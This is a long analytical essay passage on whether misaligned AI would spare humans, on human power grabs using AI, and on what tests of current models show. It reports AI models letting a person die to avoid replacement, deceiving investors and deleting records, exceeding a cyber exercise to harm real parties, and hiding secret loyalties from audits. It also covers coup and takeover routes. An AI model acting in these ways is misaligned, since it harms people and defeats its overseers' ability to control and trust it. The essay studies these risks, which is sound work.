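Soares thinks human kindness depends too much on human history to expect it in an AI. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and so raise more children, but an agent could also win allies through a reputation for honesty, or by making its reasoning easy to inspect. Human kindness is also particular in its details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating end it. Empathy may even depend on a shortcut in the brain, where people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain tends to hurt. An AI without that shortcut could respond quite differently to the same training.

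Yudkowsky makes a similar case by listing about ten features of human minds and history that helped make people kind. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from that list. If ten unrelated features each made humans a little kinder, he argues, other minds would probably have their own features with similar effects. Minds also tend to differ less in kindness if it has many small causes than if it depends on one lucky accident. He doesn't think he is singling out kindness just because humans have it, as he would be if he predicted that AIs will enjoy art, because any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will be kind.

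Christiano does find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness when people were not very clever, and it has had little time to change them since. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it grows more capable. If kindness regularly reduced the AI's reward, training would eventually remove it. He doubts this would happen unless kindness was a real handicap.

The existence of one kind species shows that a process not aimed at kindness can produce some, though not how common kind minds are. This makes it hard to justify near-certainty that an AI's regard for humans would be less than a trillionth.

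Untidy preferences could also harm people. The reader who compared the AI to a shopper suggested that it might slightly prefer an Earth without humans because it would be more beautiful or do more for economic growth. Christiano agrees that even tiny preferences for or against human survival would matter more than the few resources an AI would gain by killing people. Greenblatt answers that an AI could do as it liked with the Earth and still keep people alive using few resources. That answer doesn't address odd preferences about people themselves.

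### Learning from human writing

Language models first learn by predicting large amounts of text, most of it written by people. Nesov thinks this training could leave them with about as much concern for humanity as people would have for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if saving them took almost no resources and posed no risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this hope in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page from their book's online companion. They accept that humans pick up odd preferences from almost anything they hear about, but they suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and tribal life. They also note that an AI that came to value whatever people write about would value Hell about as much as Heaven, unless something biased it towards the things people speak of fondly.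 Text could supply that bias, since people usually describe Hell as bad. But a model could learn what people approve of without approving of it itself, so experiments on current models are relevant.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, accepts that learning from people makes AI less ruthless, but he argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that superintelligence will need another method. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences needs a way to find the rare actions that work, and Byrnes thinks there are only two in practice. One is to copy skilled humans, which he thinks gives language models almost all their abilities. The other is *consequentialism*, by which he means wanting certain results and searching for actions that bring them about. Such a search can turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a plan to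 drug the human by force.

His argument doesn't depend on whether language models become superintelligent. If they do, he thinks it will be because developers have given them the full power of consequentialism. If they don't, he thinks some other kind of AI will, also through consequentialism.

Byrnes explains why imitation would not be enough by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. To develop new sciences, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He believes only a process that judges ideas by their results could do this for so long without errors building up. Over the centuries, that process would dilute what the models first learned from people.

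In response to Byrnes, a reader objected that an AI built by adding goal-seeking to a model of human behaviour might seek human-like goals. Humans are an example of this combination. Byrnes says they built the world economy by choosing actions for their consequences, but evolution also gave them social instincts. He replies that nobody yet knows how to give an AI similar instincts.

Byrnes gives good reason to think that searching for results does not create kindness, but this doesn't show that the search would remove kindness from an AI that already had some among its goals. In MIRI's view, an AI would try to stop its final goals from changing, so it would have the same reason to protect a slight regard for people if that were one of them. Nesov similarly thinks that minimal regard would last indefinitely if AIs were competent and coordinated enough to prevent unintended drift in their own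 and their descendants' values.

Soares replies that a new AI's goals will conflict, and that small differences in how it resolves the conflicts could greatly change what it ends up wanting. He gives the example of a man who enjoys sneering at his opponents but has a faint doubt about it. After thinking it over, the man may give up sneering, even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. An AI might drop its kindness in the same way, but it might also extend its kindness, as the man does if he stops sneering. So Soares has shown that an AI's slight regard for humans could disappear on reflection, but not that it usually would.

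### Partly successful alignment

Developers will also have tried to make their AI care about people. Greenblatt thinks even commercially motivated training is reasonably likely to leave an AI with a small preference for respecting what existing agents want.

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that alignment doesn't come in degrees like this. Acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice, since it could have many other reasons for behaving well. They also argue that having some human values is different from having all of them at a low weight. In their example, engineers instil every human value except the love of novelty, and the resulting superintelligence might make people live the same "best" day over and over. This is a good objection to expecting a pleasant future, but the people in the example stay alive.

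One of Greenblatt's readers objected that if developers could make an AI care about people as they are, they would have aligned it well enough to prevent a takeover. But an AI would need much more regard for people to give up power than to spare them. If it gave humanity a weight of one in a million, it would still take the universe for the sake of everything else it wanted, and would then have enough resources to keep people alive.

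Another reader asked why developers couldn't strengthen an AI's slight regard for people until the AI was safe, if that regard is so easy to get. Developers might not know how, because training could give an AI a little concern for people without anyone understanding where it came from or how to increase it.

### An improved copy of humanity

An AI that cared about something like humans might still prefer an improved version to the people already alive. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly human, but he doesn't count it as survival if the AI then builds an "optimized" facsimile. He suggests that people who want to preserve nature might still change it deeply if they could, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of mosquitoes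 that kill children, which even keen conservationists might edit out. An AI might similarly want to edit humans.

They also list ways in which an AI could misunderstand a wish for "free people getting what they want". It could:

- grant every wish within some budget, until someone wished for humanity's destruction
- keep people apart so that they couldn't hurt each other, and let most of them ruin their own lives with badly chosen wishes
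- hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years
- count nearly all living things equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and expect that an AI would never start down this path at all.

Christiano thinks the danger that an AI trying to help humans would do something as bad as killing them is exaggerated. When ordinary people see that someone hates the help they are offering, they try something else. He imagines a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. Some of its members hope that the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, while others are sure the humans will transform their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano finds the second group unreasonable, provided that the species can communicate and has preferences about as consistent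 as human ones. The humans would only need to notice that the species didn't want to die, which doesn't require a complete theory of what it would want after ideal reflection.

Soares answered that help people accept is the greater risk. They might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start, particularly if they gained great power before they were wise enough to use it. But the argument did move him slightly towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

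By Greenblatt's definition, rewiring everyone into something unrecognisable without their consent would be extinction. But if the AI steered human culture over many generations, or confined people to the values of the 2020s, humans would have survived under an AI that misunderstood them. In most of the outcomes in the list, humans survive in this way.

### What survival could look like

In the most generous outcome, the AI leaves Earth intact and builds most of its industry in space. Greenblatt thinks this would delay the AI's expansion by less than three years, and probably by less than one. Even a three-year delay would lose it only about half a billionth of the reachable universe. That is still more than it would lose by keeping people in shelters, so an AI with very little regard for people might choose shelters instead.

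An AI could use fewer resources by *uploading* people, who would then live on only as software made from brain scans. Greenblatt estimates that this would take perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. He would count even people uploaded without their consent as survivors if they would be content with it on reflection. Soares thinks most people would regard the destruction of their bodies as death, whatever happened to the scans. If an AI uploaded a willing humanity and then dismantled the Earth, it would have killed nobody by Greenblatt's standard and everyone by the one Soares describes.

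The least demanding option is to keep only records. Nesov suggests that a superintelligence willing to give up very few resources could let humanity die out and bring it back at a more convenient time. It would start from genetic data, recover human culture from internet archives, and use AIs playing the part of humans to raise the first new generation. He says that this "kills the presently living humans". Greenblatt would call it extinction, because the new people would not really be a continuation of those who died.

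Nesov predicts that humanity will be permanently disempowered but will not go extinct. He defines "the future of humanity" as everything that develops out of modern human civilisation, which in the distant future may include few biological humans, or none. His prediction therefore doesn't imply that the people now alive will survive.

Nesov predicts that humanity will probably live well but own almost nothing if current development soon leads to AIs that can advance technology without human help. Nesov sees no reason for a superintelligence that had decided to keep humanity to treat it badly, since good government and advanced medicine would take hardly any extra matter. It could even leave people free to run their own lives. It would have to ration only matter, and with it computing power. Under that limit, no human mind could ever grow to match the strongest AIs. In the very distant future,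 as the universe ran down, a small share of matter would also limit how long people and their civilisation could last.

Nesov can explain why humans' share would stay small without assuming that the AI is hostile. For example, the AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills might also gain 10 points for each star it gives to humans and 1,000 for each star it keeps. Once people were safe, it would never give them a star that it could use itself.

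Nesov agrees that all this requires at least minimal alignment. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who won't hand over $77 just because he can afford it. Nesov replies that billionaires do give money away, but they face far more good causes than they could fund. He argues that humanity is a single cause that an AI could hardly overlook, and that supporting it would take only a modest share of the AI's matter and computing power.

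He thinks the remaining danger of extinction lies mainly in the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, when people could still threaten them and sparing people would be riskier. That period might last for decades. The first AIs to match humans might themselves fear building a superintelligence they couldn't align, and try to stop anyone from building one. This could bring them into conflict with a humanity that still had powerful AIs of its own.

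## The case that permanent power in a few human hands is the greater danger

If developers solve the alignment problem, their AI will reliably do what the people controlling it intend, and those people may intend to rule the world. Stefan Torges argues in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) that the abilities a misaligned AI could use to take over would let whoever controls an aligned AI do the same. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from misalignment. They reject the common view that everything depends on alignment, with humanity either permanently losing power to AI or using aligned AI to solve its other problems.

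About two weeks after Coxon's resignation, the journalist Carl Franzen made a popular version of this case in VentureBeat's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Franzen believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people could use friendly AIs to fight a hostile one. He is more worried about people using AI to kill and harm one another. His first reason conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, under which a highly intelligent AI could value almost anything. The case made by researchers who fear human rule doesn't depend on that reason. They also fear something more specific than Franzen does, that a few people could gain power nobody could ever take back.

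### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence explains much of what states do for their citizens. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Soldiers and police can also refuse an order, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government, so a ruler who treats the population they come from too badly risks being overthrown.

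A coup requires the same cooperation. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would make this cooperation unnecessary. They mean AI that surpasses the top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimate that if such an AI needed no more computation than a human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

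With a workforce like that, a ruler could answer a general strike by replacing the strikers. The ruler could later replace the generals and ministers who had helped with the coup, and would then need nobody's support.

### How a small group could seize power

The most direct method is to make AI workers openly loyal to one leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a country that hurries to replace its soldiers with robots because a rival is threatening it. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. The robots will therefore sometimes carry out illegal orders from the head of state, including orders that help with a coup.

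A head of state who demanded such obedience might seem reasonable, since many formally command their armed forces. A robot that put the law first would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insisted was legal, and in a constitutional crisis it would have to decide which authority was right. People may not trust a machine with that judgment. A coup could also succeed if only part of the army consisted of robots. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other units from intervening.

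An AI could also be secretly loyal, seeming to serve the army or the government while working for somebody else. According to Forethought, the most likely culprit is the head of a leading AI company who has already replaced the engineers with obedient AIs. The chief executive could order those AIs to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that. By the time an army bought and tested the company's AI, the loyalty could be several generations old, and the AI would try to hide it to pass the tests.

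Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. But this deception is basic and easy to discover, and it takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice anyone trying it on a prominent model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect both kinds of detection to become harder. Outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, and a company whose developers are all AIs has few employees left to notice anything. The three researchers recommend independent audits with full access to a model's training data. They also want armies to develop their systems with AI from several companies, so that a loyalty hidden in one company's AI could not spread through an entire force.

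Someone with sole use of the strongest AI models could seize power even if the army used no AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research and invents years' worth of technology in months. It earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the robots manufacture tiny drones, which neutralise the most important officials and patrol the capital. Building a private army used to take many people a long time, so somebody would notice and stop it, but the robots build this one quickly and without human workers. In other scenarios, a president hacks the army's robots, or uses AI advisers to win elections by a landslide and then dissolves the legislature.

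Sole use of the strongest models requires a large lead over everyone else. Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years. But a few months could become a very large lead once AI does most AI research. If research went ten times faster, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth two and a half years of progress at the old speed. The leading company might also restrict its most dangerous models to a few senior people, and it would no longer need to give human researchers access.

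### Exclusive access in late 2026

Some of this narrowing has already happened. Madison Mills reported in Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, and reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used one unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. The strongest models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, so people at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing new models and use them only internally.

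Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it also leaves everyone else with weaker AI. Cotra instead wants a rule requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. The precautions against the two dangers therefore conflict. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company is also responsible for how it uses its own models.

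On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses in the first half of 2027.

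For some time, a small number of people knew about flaws in the internet's security that the public did not. They warned the government, but someone planning a coup could have kept the flaws secret. However, two companies found weaknesses separately. An executive who hoarded such a discovery could not have counted on being the only one to have it, and a government that learned of it from a competitor would have had time to prepare. This kind of power is far less useful to a plotter when two laboratories are equally advanced than when one is years ahead.

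### Why such power could last

Dictators die, their enforcers change sides, and later leaders lose interest in the founder's cause. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could prevent all three. They conclude that an AI-run institution strong enough to defend itself against outsiders could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

Succession is a weak point of human regimes, because each new leader may want something different. If each handover has a 90% chance of preserving the founder's goals, the chance that those goals survive ten handovers is about 35%. An AI doesn't age, so it could pursue a ruler's goals long after the ruler's death without needing a successor. Torges counts this as control by a small group, even if the group steps back after setting the AI's goals.

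A regime could guard against drift in its AI's goals because digital information is easy to protect. Suppose it keeps three copies of those goals, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. If the regime compares the copies every year and restores any that differs from the other two, the safeguard fails only when at least two become corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million per year, and more copies would reduce it further.

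AI enforcers would also be more reliable than human ones. Human police can take bribes, pity a prisoner or decide the regime is about to fall. A ruler could staff the police with copies of one AI after checking its loyalty, and set some copies to watch the others.

Permanence is still a demanding standard. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. No human government has come close, and an AI regime could do so only after dealing with foreign rivals, rebellions and unforeseen accidents.

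Exact copying also preserves mistakes. If a ruler describes the goals badly, every copy will contain that description, and the AI may apply it in ways the ruler would have hated. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a strong argument that AI could keep a regime's goals stable, but it applies only if the ruler has given the AI the intended goals and has no serious rivals left.

### How likely a takeover by a few people is

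Torges estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. All his estimates assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment in time. He counts a group as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it.

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, perhaps by stealing models, sabotaging competitors or investing on a scale they can't match. Torges gives this route 2 to 10%. Autocrats already face few checks and have firm control of their armies, but their countries are behind in most aspects of AI. In the other large route, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Torges also includes a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, a route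 that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar did not cover.

Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8%. Torges thinks the main obstacle for a company is its own government, which could notice the company's growing power and step in.

Torges acknowledges that these numbers are rough. He based them on his own judgment and a simple model whose inputs are also his own judgments, and he got the total by adding the midpoints of wide ranges. Nearly all his routes also depend on some country gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which he thinks is about 70% likely. If the true chance were 35%, those routes would be about half as likely. His ranking of the routes is therefore more useful than the total. The ranking rests on the fact that heads of government, unlike company executives, currently have armies.

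### Losing power without a seizure

Torges leaves out futures in which power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power this way, without any AI plotting against humanity. In their account, companies and governments keep replacing people with AI because it works better, until people no longer have any influence over these institutions.

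In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of national income. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they do useful work. If AI does the work, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to firms that used AI, and a state that kept human soldiers and officials would fall behind its rivals. Voters could ask their government to intervene, but by then it might get most of its taxes from AI companies, which would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

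Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this. In the milder one, people grow richer but lose their say. They still vote, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities, even though the economy is booming. The researchers think this could plausibly end in human extinction. If so, everyone could die without a takeover, and even without any single AI disobeying its developers. For example, companies could use obedient AI to lawfully buy up the farmland that people needed.

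However, people would have many years to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress would continue uninterrupted while people gradually lost power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress. Workers who could still vote, and whose labour the state still needed, could force a government to tax AI heavily or ban it from certain jobs. Kulveit and colleagues are right that competition between states would put a country that did this alone at a disadvantage, but that shows only that resistance would be difficult.

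Unrest could also lead to a deliberate seizure of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that upheaval makes coups more likely, and that a government which taxes AI companies instead of citizens has less reason to care whether citizens prosper. Citizens who had lost their economic importance would struggle to resist a president who wanted to stay in office permanently.

Coups and gradual disempowerment call for different remedies. A coup has plotters, and a law-abiding AI could refuse to help them. In gradual disempowerment, there may be no illegal order to refuse, and even the people at the top may not control where society is going.

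### Governments, rivals and disobedient AI

Many people expect governments to stop any company that became too powerful. Torges thinks they usually could, so he gives company leaders only 8%. Cotra is less confident. If one company's AI were far ahead, the police and the army might have to rely on it for protection, even against that same AI. If the AI put the chief executive's orders first, the government would be relying on a system that could secretly work against it. The company could instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the army.

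To stop a company, a government also has to know what the company is doing and want to intervene. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Three days before the signing, CNN reported that OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The government still has all its coercive powers, but this agreement would give it little warning that it needed to use them.

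Even a government that did act might not spread power more widely. One reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, which would give the president or prime minister a great deal of control over what the strongest AIs are trained to do. That would prevent a chief executive from taking over but make it easier for a head of government to do so.

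Another objection is that rivals will keep one another in check. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that power is still widely spread. Electoral democracies are home to more than two billion people, the largest economy accounts for at most a quarter of the world's income, and even the largest company takes in less than 1%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a dispute about whether AI could upset the military balance. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that nuclear weapons would no longer deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to soon erase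 any country's lead.

These are good reasons to doubt that being first guarantees control of the world. They are weaker if AI speeds up research so much that the leader gains years' worth of technology before spies can steal it or rivals can build countermeasures. The rivals might also stop competing and share power among themselves, as in the deal between heads of state that Torges describes.

Policies that keep several competitors evenly matched to prevent a dictatorship could make an AI takeover more likely. Cotra points out that companies in a close race have less time to make their AI safe. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China could start a war or end with humans losing control of AI.

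The last objection is that nobody can rule through an AI that doesn't obey. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that today's training methods will not produce the goals developers intend, then a chief executive can't make a superintelligence loyal, openly or secretly. Forethought accepts that someone might attempt a coup with AI that only pretended to be loyal. The coup could succeed until the AI took power for itself. By then the plotter would have replaced the human soldiers who might have resisted the AI.

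However, partly successful alignment might be enough for a coup but not for a permanent dictatorship. An AI that followed orders for a month could win a coup for someone, even if its goals would have diverged from theirs after a year. Keeping power for ever requires an AI that keeps obeying as it becomes far more capable than the person it serves.

This also limits what Torges's 23% can show about which danger is greater. Leave aside which outcome would be worse, and consider only how likely each is once superintelligence arrives. Let *a* be the probability that developers solve alignment in time, and let *t* be the probability of an AI takeover if they don't. On Torges's figure, control by a few people is the likelier outcome if

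0.23*a* > *t*(1 − *a*)

If an AI takeover is certain whenever alignment fails (*t* = 1), someone would have to be at least 81% confident that developers will solve alignment to consider control by a few people more likely than an AI takeover. If *t* is one half, the threshold falls to about 68%. Yudkowsky and Soares are far less confident than that, so they can accept everything Torges writes about human takeovers and still regard misaligned AI as the more likely danger.

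The same formula can compare control by a few people with extinction if *t* is instead the probability that an alignment failure kills everyone. If a quarter of failures did so, control by a few people would be more likely than extinction as long as developers had more than about a 52% chance of solving alignment.

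## What today's AI systems show about regard for humans

Christiano and Soares argue about kindness largely from one example, the human species. Language models are a second example. Developers train them on human writing and then train them to be helpful, and researchers can observe how the models treat people when harming those people would help them achieve a goal. If this kind of training produces some regard for humans that could outlast a failure of alignment, these models should show traces of it.

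In such tests, an indifferent model would harm people whenever that helped with its task, a model with slight regard would give up a little to avoid harming them, and a hostile model would harm them even when it gained nothing.

In many experiments, indifference and slight regard can produce the same behavior. A model that lets someone die to avoid being replaced may be indifferent to that person, or it may care about them but care more about not being replaced. Sparing humanity would take very little of a ruling AI's resources, so the most informative tests would be those in which a model gives up almost nothing by sparing people. But researchers looking for danger tend to build tests in which the model has a lot to gain from doing harm.

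Understanding what people want also doesn't show that a model cares about them. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Someone trying to swindle people would need the same knowledge, so this result fits all three hypotheses.

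### What models say human lives are worth

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers put each question in both orders, repeated it, and then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. They treated each outcome's score as varying randomly around an average μ with a spread σ, so that the chance of a model preferring *x* to *y* is

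P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give a 50% chance, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84%. The scores fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples went in a circle, with the model preferring the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

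To find out how a model trades one good against another, the researchers varied the quantity *N* of each good and fitted a curve of the form

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Two quantities with the same U are worth the same to the model. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

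These answers are ugly, but an indifferent agent would not give them, because it would have no exchange rate for human lives. A hostile agent would prefer fewer survivors to more. GPT-4o's answers express unequal regard for people, and less regard for them than for itself, but still far more than the one part in a billion that an AI might need to spare humanity.

The logarithm in the curve also bears on whether an AI would go on sparing people once it was very rich. Suppose an AI divides resources *R* between people, who get *x*, and its other projects, and values both logarithmically, with weights *p* and *q*. It then maximises *p* ln *x* + *q* ln(*R* − *x*), and the best choice is

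*x* = *R* × *p* / (*p* + *q*)

People get the same share however large *R* becomes. Greenblatt has this kind of caring in mind, and his critic thought a superintelligence would have outgrown it. This is only a hint, though, because Mazeika and colleagues fitted their curves to lives and years of healthy life, and nobody has asked a model to divide up galaxies.

Later work casts doubt on the exact numbers. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 statements from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. For each pairing of a statement with an alternative, a model passed if it chose each version at least as often as every worse version. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3%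 of the time when it answered immediately and 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not always increase with size.

The test is strict. A dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, so a model could fail often and still have a rough order of preference. But the results make it hard to treat ten American lives for one Japanese life as a fixed exchange rate. Mazeika's team later said the exchange rates came much closer to one for one when models reasoned before answering. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) repeated the exercise in five deployment contexts, with 50 outcomes that included deaths averted in seven regions of the world and the model's own preservation. It argues that the context reshapes a model's values.

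GPT-4o's apparent selfishness may be equally inconsistent. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) gave eight models trade-offs involving threats to themselves, such as shutdown, deletion and restrictions on their abilities, and varied the severity of the threats. Of 48 combinations of model and type of threat, only five showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. An agent that consistently put itself ahead of people should have responded to the severity of the threats.

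### What models do when they have to act

People's survey answers often differ from what they do, and the same may be true of models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer, and the researchers scored features of the questions on the Elo scale used in chess. Questions where a very helpful answer was possible gained 204 points, which means a model would choose one over an otherwise similar question about 76% of the time. Questions where an answer risked doing harm lost 120 points. The models also preferred questions from people who sounded distressed.

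Models tend to help people even when free to do something else, which is evidence against both indifference and hostility. But a model gives up nothing by choosing one question over another, and developers heavily reward helpfulness. Some other preferences are harder to trace to training, such as a marked dislike of real estate tasks. This modestly supports Christiano's view that minds develop messy preferences that nobody planned.

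The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would help. Such questions lost 310 points, so a model would choose one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. If it is a form of regard, it is regard for pleasing people at the expense of what is good for them.

Models have shown less regard for people in tests where they had something to gain by harming them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that leading models in their 2025 study took harmful actions in staged scenarios, one of which involved murder. In that scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen to survive. An automatic alert had called for help, and most of the models were willing to cancel it.

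If the models had slight regard for humans, it did not save the executive. The scenario can't show whether they had any, because the executive's death removed a threat to the model and to the goal in its instructions. A better test would replace the executive with a stranger whose death would gain the model nothing. A model with slight regard would let the alert go out, while an indifferent model would have no preference.

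A fraud scenario in the 2026 study comes closer to that, because the people at risk are strangers to the model. GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company and wants to hide from his investors that he paid himself $35,000. In one run, the model sent all 11 investors a misleading figure and deleted the record of the payment, though it later refused to falsify board minutes. In another, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the notices, found stronger evidence of fraud, told the company's lawyer, and warned investors after Marcus had ordered it to stop.

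An indifferent model would have had no reason to warn them. Yet the same model in the same scenario also helped to cheat them, so whatever concern it has for strangers is easily overridden. The third run also shows that an AI can disobey its user out of what looks like concern for other people, and some AIs might take power because they believe it would be good for people.

The strongest evidence for indifference comes from harm that researchers did not stage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's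 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three earlier incidents partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

The data was worth nothing outside the test, so the model let real people be harmed for very little gain. This is the kind of harm MIRI describes in its argument. But the model may have had some regard for people and failed to apply it, for instance by persuading itself that everything it encountered was part of the simulation. Anthropic names motivated reasoning as the other cause of the incidents. A person who talks themselves into believing that nobody will get hurt is careless, but not wholly indifferent to other people's lives.

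### How narrow training can produce hostility

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, which means training them a little further, on examples of computer code with security holes. The examples did not mention people or AI. Afterwards the models gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*. They also ran a control in which the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course, as described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the models had evidently learned from the apparent intention behind the code rather than from the code itself.

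A model that calls for human enslavement when it has nothing to gain is hostile, at least in words. Neither indifference nor slight regard for humans explains this. The training that caused it was brief and had nothing to do with humanity, which makes hostility look less far-fetched than it does if one thinks of an AI's goals as drawn at random from all possible goals.

One explanation is that a model learns from human writing to imitate many characters, including villains, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples leads it to imitate a villain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a set of directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to such characters and exist before any fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout the harmful fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful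 training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

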